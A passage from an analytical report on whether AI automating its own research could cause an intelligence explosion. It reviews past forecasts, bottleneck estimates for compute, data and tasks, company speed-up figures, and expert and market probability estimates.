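To be a forecast, the claim must also either state that the event will happen or give its probability. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, which is a little over sixfold a year. Five years at that pace would improve efficiency about ten-thousandfold. Someone could therefore forecast a 10% chance that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard will fall by a factor of ten thousand within some twelve-month period before 2031. If 2030 ends without such a period, we will know that the event didn't happen.

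This is still only a claim about speed, whereas predicting an intelligence explosion also means making a claim about what causes that speed. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because more money, compute or researchers can speed up progress without making the feedback stronger. A good test would therefore also record how many people the companies employed, how much compute they used, and how much of the work AI did.

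Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a test of the cause. Besides an intelligence explosion, they define a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps progress speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. They calculate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%. That estimate could easily be wrong, because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, but better data could correct it. No data could test their definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires progress to reach infinity. As Ord shows, whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire future course, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Even growth of 10% one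 month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

### Vinge's window

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He kept those dates in his notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), but called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so the forecast would not be wrong if a catastrophe came first.

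He described what we might see if he was wrong. Computer hardware would stop improving at its usual rate in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. We would have very powerful machines that never "wake up". Few forecasters describe so clearly how their forecast could fail, but he didn't say which measure of hardware he meant or how much its improvement would have to slow.

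The claim lacks a defined quantity to measure. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence include people working closely with machines, and he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Judges in 2031 could therefore disagree about whether the event had happened years earlier or not at all, depending on how strict they were. The size of the acceleration is also unclear. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff" that takes years, and said its beginning and end might be "a matter of debate".

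So Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive, though the forecast is loosely worded and has four years left to run. We can't score his claim that our models would then fail, because he gave no way to tell a failed model from an ordinary bad prediction.

### Kurzweil's date

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, is more exact. He put the singularity in 2045 and said the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which he took to be the combined capacity of all living human brains. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, it buys a billion times that capacity.

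Kurzweil's forecast about the price of computing can be tested because that price is measured and the forecast gives a size and a date. If $1,000 buys far less computing in 2045 than he predicted, he will have been wrong. He also bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Both are real forecasts, and he deserves credit for making them.

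But these forecasts are about hardware and conversation. AI Impacts asks why the great change should come when a year's new machines are a billion times as powerful as all human brains, rather than in the early 2030s, when Kurzweil expected them to match human brains. Kurzweil gives no mechanism that would start at the billionfold level. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defines the Singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. People could argue for decades about whether that had happened. Penguin, which publishes a later book of his, still gives 2045 as the date but describes a different event, in which people connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent.

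Kurzweil predicted that by 2014 the world would make twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We still can't say whether he was right, because nobody has a unit for measuring the progress of technology as a whole.

### Years into months

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its speed and cause, which is much closer to something we can measure than a point where models fail. But "years into months" covers a wide range. Two years of progress in eleven months is a little over twice the old pace, and ten years in one month is 120 times. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic almost meets the loosest reading, while the strictest would be unlike anything in the history of technology. Chan and colleagues also call the acceleration "dramatic", which suggests they mean more than a doubling, but not how much more.

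The calculation is far more precise than the definition. By the end of the 17 months it covers, training efficiency would double about every two weeks. If doubling still took four months, either the equation or one of its assumptions would be wrong. But nobody can tell when the 17 months begin without an agreed sign that AI does all the work, and a defender could blame any disappointing result on an unforeseen bottleneck.

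Vinge and Kurzweil therefore made forecasts, but the parts we can check are about the arrival of superhuman intelligence, the price of computing and a test of conversation, not about AI speeding up its own improvement. Chan and colleagues describe that acceleration better than either, but say only that it could happen. To make their calculation a forecast, they would have to say how we will know that automation is complete, and give a date for it and a probability for the tenfold acceleration that follows.

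## Whether the feedback would overcome its obstacles

The calculation of a tenfold acceleration within 17 months accounts for only one of the obstacles that Chan and colleagues list, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It leaves out the compute that experiments need, the supply of data, the tasks AI can't yet do and the months a training run takes. Researchers have tried to measure several of these obstacles, mostly with poor data. The same data support opposite conclusions about compute, which may be the most important obstacle.

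### Ideas get harder to find

Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more researchers, because the same chips can run more of them. But each new idea is harder to find than the last. The returns to research effort, *r*, determine which effect is stronger. If doubling a field's research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of its software, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, *r* is 2. After full automation, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and fades when *r* is below 1.

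Chan and colleagues write this as an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is research effort. λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β.

The estimates behind the tenfold figure come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. As a stand-in for research effort, they counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They then estimated which values of *r* best explain how fast each field's software had improved. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the error ranges are very wide, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The ranges for the other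 two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so either field could be well below the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a count of language papers misses work in other fields that language models depend on. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that owes a lot to computer vision. They also had only one average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They suspect that a better count of academic research would raise *r*. Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because the models were getting bigger.

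Chan and colleagues get from these estimates to a tenfold acceleration as follows:

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39.
2. If AI does all the work, and research effort grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.
3. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
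4. Multiplying by 1.31 about 8.5 times gives 10, so nine doublings are enough. With 4.5 months for the first, they take the 17 months.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on *r*. The table changes only *r*, keeping β at 1 and starting from the same 4.5 months.

| *r* | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | None is enough |
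| 1.1 | 5 years | 10 billionfold |
| 1.2 | 2 years 7 months | 100,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 17 months | About 300-fold |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13-fold |

All five values lie within the 90% range of at least two of the three fields. The right-hand column matters because software can't improve forever. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. If *r* is 1.1, software must become ten billion times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and it may well reach a ceiling first. An *r* slightly above 1 might therefore never produce anything people would call an explosion.

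The timing also depends on λ and β separately, and Ho and Whitfill think the data are too poor to pin down either. They hope only that the ratio is more reliable than its parts. We have good reason to doubt the λ of 1.40, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. We would expect progress to less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take 32 months instead of 17.

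### Experiments need compute

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million artificial researchers sharing the chips used by a few thousand people would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. This would matter less if better researchers chose their experiments well enough to need fewer of them. But every promising idea might need a large test, in which case extra researchers would add little without more chips.

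Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the model the estimate is 2.58, which means labour and compute are easy to swap. In the other it is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

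The two versions differ in their assumptions about what research needs. In the first, it needs compute. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on chips, which suggests that compute can substitute for labour.

In the second version, research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If compute costs half as much but the model is twenty times as large, a full-size test costs ten times as much. Experiments therefore became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This makes experiments and labour look like complements, meaning that extra researchers can't easily make up for fewer experiments.

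Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no time series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true fraction was different but constant, the error would do little harm. If the fraction changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed fraction implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

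The implications of *r* depend on which version we choose. If labour and compute are substitutes, an *r* above 1 is enough for growth to accelerate. If they are complements, growth can keep accelerating without more compute only if ideas become so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers alone would have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which compute never blocks progress completely, but adding labour without compute helps less. From OpenAI's 2024 budget, they estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Software improvements would then increase only the remaining third, so *r* has to be divided by three. This lowers the estimate from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is below 1, so the feedback would die out. The correction appears in the technical appendix of the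 article that supplies the higher figures. Chan and colleagues use those figures without it, on the stated condition that no other bottleneck emerges. An official who is told that *r* is probably above 1 should ask whether the estimate allows for compute.

A compute bottleneck might arrive too late to prevent an explosion. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a standard formula that limits the speed-up to about thirtyfold, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. This assumes that labour and compute are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. At thirty times the old pace, a year of progress would take 12 days, which is an intelligence explosion by almost any definition. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights for labour and compute, the same formula limits the speed-up to twofold.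 Davidson quotes Epoch AI's admission that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity.

The best way around the bottleneck would be to learn from small experiments what will work in large models. Researchers can already do this for some questions but not for others. The transformer, for instance, improves large models a lot but small models relatively little. Efficiency improvements alone don't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the full training run in the same proportion, and the company then trains a larger model.

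### Data may run short

Companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People can also write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may struggle once the model is better than they are.

Companies increasingly let a model attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and it should also work in much of AI research, where researchers can measure whether a program trains faster. It works less well in biology, where checking an answer may take months. Cunningham and colleagues add that better filtering of old data is probably a one-time gain, whereas AI systems might keep producing new practice problems.

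The evidence is thin, partly because hardly anyone outside the companies knows what they spend on data. It suggests that a shortage of data would mostly limit the range of tasks at which AI improves rapidly, rather than prevent an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI research. AI could improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at tasks without quick, clear answers, such as judging whether a drug is safe over decades. A government would then have to deal with very powerful AI in computer security while getting little help from AI in its hospitals.

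### Some tasks resist automation

If AI does most of a job and people have to do the rest, the people set the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit this puts on research, even with unlimited compute:

maximum capacity = human capacity ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is another elasticity of substitution, between tasks. It describes how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is zero, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortfall on another at all.

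| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up if σ is 0 | Maximum speed-up if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the first half of the tasks produces far less acceleration than automating the last tenth. A sceptic can use this to explain why so much automation has brought so little acceleration, while a believer can reply, from the same table, that the small effect so far cannot be used to predict what will happen when AI can do 95% of the tasks.

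It therefore matters which tasks remain, and the evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. After this single instruction, the system did so smoothly and without help, then tried out improvements with some success. The resulting model was very weak because the system had little compute.

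Judgement is harder to assess. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which compared its Mythos Preview model's research decisions with those of its human researchers. The model's decisions were better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them have the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. A high score on that index evidently doesn't mean that a model can take over a research job.

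### Training runs take months

Adding researchers can't make a training run finish sooner if the chips are already running at full capacity. Chan and colleagues report that the longest runs take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence of how much training time would slow an explosion. Yet in their calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, a pace at which six doublings would occur during one three-month run.

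A company can shorten the wait by training a finished model further, which takes less time than starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given standard. How far either approach can go is unknown.

Some research steps also have to happen in order, as when a second experiment depends on the result of the first. The standard equation ignores this. Ho and Whitfill point out that, under the equation, enough researchers would make software infinitely good almost at once, though no number of brilliant people could really do that in five minutes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines the usual inference, which rests on whether software has historically improved faster than research effort grew. Limits on parallel work weaken that inference, because a pattern from years when effort grew two- or threefold may not hold when it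 grows a thousandfold. As the title suggests, such limits are a better argument for a later explosion than for none, though even a year's delay could be very valuable to a government.

### Models of the whole loop

The obstacles interact, so two groups of economists have modelled the loop as a whole. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) covers sectors beyond software, and research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help people write software. Higher output also funds more research, which creates a second loop. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

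In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research and just 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. This singularity is mathematical, so it shows the direction of the model rather than what anyone should expect to see. They also find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough, but sceptics dispute whether it will. The paper still weakens a common argument against an explosion, namely that a feedback loop too weak in software must be too weak overall.

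Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* reaches a similar view by judgement. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are slower because they need factories.

Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the quicker loop inside AI companies, and try to put numbers on it. A self-sustaining acceleration requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

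- **The return to research**, which they put at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while staff and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The gain in research effort from better models.** This is the one that nobody has measured properly.

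To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so their threshold is roughly 15% per point. The estimate of 9% for recent models comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times is about a fourfold increase. To meet the threshold over those 16 points, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

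Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. The return of 1 is also doubtful. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now more than tripling each year and algorithms aren't improving any faster, the return has fallen below 1 and the threshold has risen.

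Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI is better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

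### What the companies measure

Only the AI companies can observe most of these quantities directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. We therefore depend on what the companies choose to publish, and they measure different things.

Anthropic has published the most striking figures. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

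Estimates of the resulting speed-up are less consistent. When its engineers reported the fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic said that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers' labour about five times as fast would be enough. METR then found a doubled pace in October. Unless productivity had risen tenfold in about six months, either Anthropic's estimate was far too pessimistic or something other than AI caused most of the acceleration.

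*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another gap. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double, while the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate only slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, but it mattered because the report compared progress with an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

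Bot Mutiny reported that METR's main estimate of the acceleration is a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025. Such results can also change greatly with the choice of starting point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in Anthropic's own data from the spring, progress becomes 1.86 times as fast if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it starts one model later, though the second figure covers only about two months.

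A speed-up of this size has also happened recently from a different cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on its index to April 2024, when AI systems did very little AI research. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without a feedback loop.

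OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, but they also count it among the voluntary reports that together remain incomplete and uneven. OpenAI's hundredfold figure for coding agents can easily mislead. It describes growth in a share, which can't exceed 100%, so the share must have started at 1% or less. The figure shows that OpenAI finds AI labour much more useful than before, but it doesn't measure how much research that labour produces.

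Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its latest model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

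Both Google statements could be true. AI may now produce much of the improvement that people used to, while the total grows no faster. A company can also release models more often without improving them more each year. Or the situation may have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been talking up the product. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the index.

### How automation can rise while progress stays the same

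A hypothetical research project takes ten weeks: four of programming, two of deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and four of waiting for experiments. If an AI agent makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the project would still take six weeks. And if every team in the company finishes its programming early, they will all want the same chips sooner, and the four weeks of waiting may become five.

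According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, AI companies have needed to triple their research inputs every year to keep progress steady. An AI workforce that tripled research effort every year would therefore only replace the growth that came from hiring and buying chips. Automation would rise quickly, but progress would continue at the same rate. Progress would speed up only if AI made research effort more than triple each year.

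More effort may also go into software just to offset slower growth in compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at the same rate, and a tenfold acceleration in software would speed up overall progress only fivefold. Official bodies should check whether a forecast is about software progress or overall AI progress.

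Finally, the loop may never get beyond the weak form of recursive self-improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, find that a system can keep producing better agents while its method for improving them stays the same. Feedback of some kind is common in technology, but "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth" (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Better computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without an explosion.

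By the same arithmetic, AI progress could still speed up once AI can also choose the experiments and learn more from small ones. An official therefore shouldn't infer an explosion from a rising share of automated work, or dismiss one because progress hasn't yet sped up.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

Better models of the feedback loop won't settle much while their inputs are guesses. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data and should turn to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could measure and, in their view, feasibly share. Five measurements would help most in deciding between the two sides.

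| What to measure | What would favour an explosion | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How research speeds up when some teams, chosen at random, get more AI labour and others get more compute | More labour alone brings most of the gain | Extra labour achieves little without extra compute |
| Whether improvements found in small models also work in the largest ones | They usually do | They usually disappear or shrink |
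| How much of software progress comes from data, and who produces the data | AI can produce the useful data itself | Progress depends on data from people or slow experiments |
| How much more research a company completes with each new model than with the last | More than about 15% per index point, and rising | Well below 15%, and flat |
| Which research tasks still need people, and how long they take | The remaining tasks are few and shrinking | The same few tasks hold up every project |

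The 15% in the table depends on the return to research, which depends on how each company divides its budget among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. A government could require companies to report this spending, and a single year of figures would replace one of the weakest assumptions in the field.

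Some of the experiments are expensive. Testing whether an improvement still works in the largest models requires training one of them, which only a few companies can do. Randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute would also disrupt their work, although it would be cheaper for a company to vary the AI labour instead of the human labour.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a company could spend a week surveying its research managers. It would ask how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. If the managers said that doubling both would double their progress, but that doubling the researchers alone would add only 10%, compute would be a severe bottleneck. If doubling the researchers alone would add 80%, compute would hardly be a bottleneck.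 The answers would be opinions, with all the faults of staff surveys, but the managers decide every day whether to ask for another researcher or more chips.

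## What surveys and probability estimates can tell a government

Until companies make such measurements, a government that wants a probability has to rely on people's judgement or on share prices. Many figures are available, from 4% a year to 65%, but most are estimates of something other than what a minister would want to know about an intelligence explosion.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

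*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Most expected AI to help with programming first, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last stages would be. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Eleven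 people mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

The interviewees had explanations for the split. Some at the companies had watched progress from the inside and seen one objection after another fail. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that anyone who raises the subject there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to be biased, since the companies attract believers and need to impress investors, while academics have reputations to protect. An official can't tell from the split who is right, but a panel drawn from only one group will probably give a skewed answer.

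A result of 20 out of 25 doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers hold this view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who agree to spend an hour on this subject probably take it more seriously than those who don't. Calling a risk severe and urgent also doesn't mean thinking it likely, and the paper reports no probabilities. Some of the counts are unreliable too. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep such systems increasingly to themselves, but in the results section, the figure is only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer.

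### What thousands of researchers answered

Larger surveys do give probabilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Some respondents were asked how likely it was that this argument is broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was "even chance", which the survey defined as 41–60%. It had been the same in 2016.

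The question is conditional on AI already doing nearly all the research, so someone who expects that to happen in 2100, or never, could still answer 50%. It is also about technology in general, and about what the feedback *could* do. Summarising the result as "AI researchers see a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion" would therefore be misleading.

Respondents were more cautious when asked what would happen within a set time after the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after such machines arrive, and an 80% chance after thirty years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

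We can combine these answers into a rough forecast with a date. In 2023, respondents gave such machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If there is then a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years, the chance of both is 2%. This estimate leaves out an explosion started by systems that are good only at AI research, which is the kind Chan and colleagues worry about. But the calculation shows how far a 50% answer to a conditional question can be from a forecast for this decade.

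The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, their answers came to 17 years. When they were given numbers of years and asked for probabilities, their answers implied 34 years. Respondents expected that machines could do every *task* by 2047 but every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. If a change of wording can move an estimate by decades, the difference between 15% and 20% in such a survey means very little.

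### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that "rapid" progress would best describe AI in 2030, compared with 47% for "moderate" progress and 39% for "slow". The superforecasters gave rapid progress about 13%, and the public 18%.

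In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all work in homes and factories faster than people. This describes what AI can do in 2030, but not how quickly it got there or who did the research. Human researchers might develop these capabilities without any feedback loop. An intelligence explosion confined to software might also happen without producing such capable robots. The 14% could therefore be higher or lower than the chance of an intelligence explosion.

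The newer survey's figure is at least a real probability, because people divided 100% between the three scenarios according to how likely they thought expert judges were to choose each one. Officials shouldn't take this for granted. In 2025 the same institute reported that experts on another of its panels saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the panel had actually estimated what percentage of its members would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. Someone who was certain that exactly 23% would choose it would also have answered 23%. The institute later corrected its wording.

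The economists expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year until 2030, and by only 3.3% a year in the scenario with rapid AI progress. They mentioned how slowly new technologies spread and how long it takes to build power plants and data centres. A finance ministry therefore can't infer from a modest growth forecast that AI progress will be slow.

The sample was also less eminent than the institute's phrase "leading economists" suggests. About 150 of the nearly 4,900 experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited as well known.

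### A probability derived from share prices

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour may reveal more than a questionnaire. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, use it to estimate a chance of about 4% a year of an AI "boom" after 2030. They get there as follows:

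1. **The size of a boom.** Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022, and on current projections will invest $2,452 billion over the four years from 2024 to 2027. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, $155 billion was just enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. For the later spending to pay off, productivity in the AI sector must have risen about 2.7-fold. A boom is another jump of that size.
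2. **The growth that investors expect.** In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of share prices. The paper assumes that investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, made up of 2.7% from safe government bonds and 5% for the risk of owning shares. Dividends provide about one percentage point of this, so growth in dividends has to provide the other seven.
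3. **The chance of a boom.** A 2.7-fold jump adds 1.7 times the existing productivity. If booms are the only source of growth, the yearly chance *p* has to satisfy p × 1.7 = 7%, which makes *p* about 4%.

Over ten years, 4% a year adds up to roughly a one in three chance of at least one boom.

The third step is the weakest, because it attributes all the growth investors expect from 500 companies of all kinds to AI booms. If two of the seven points came from ordinary growth, the chance would fall to about 3% a year. The chance also depends on the size of the boom. If a boom only doubled productivity, the chance would rise to 7%, because smaller booms would have to come more often to produce the same growth. The 4% is a rough calculation from share prices and several assumptions, and even the prices may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept that the investment could be a bubble, or that the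 five companies may be building more than they can all use because each hopes to win the same market.

The same paper gives a 25% chance to an outcome it labels "singularity". Officials should be especially careful with this figure because it comes from an assumption rather than from share prices. The paper assumes a 50% chance of a further boom in 2029 and again in 2030, on the grounds that 50% expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, so the chance of both booms is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In that case AI would make the economy 58% larger by 2030. This would be astonishing growth, but no quantity would become infinite and AI need not have improved itself. A minister would therefore be wrong to tell parliament that economists had found a 25% chance of the singularity.

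### Estimates of different events

Individual experts also give estimates. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65% and calls that estimate provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "minimal AGI" he means, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can do. The table lists his estimate with others.

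| Who | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil | About 20% | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | More than 50% | The same | Before 2029 |
| Shane Legg | 65% | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 |
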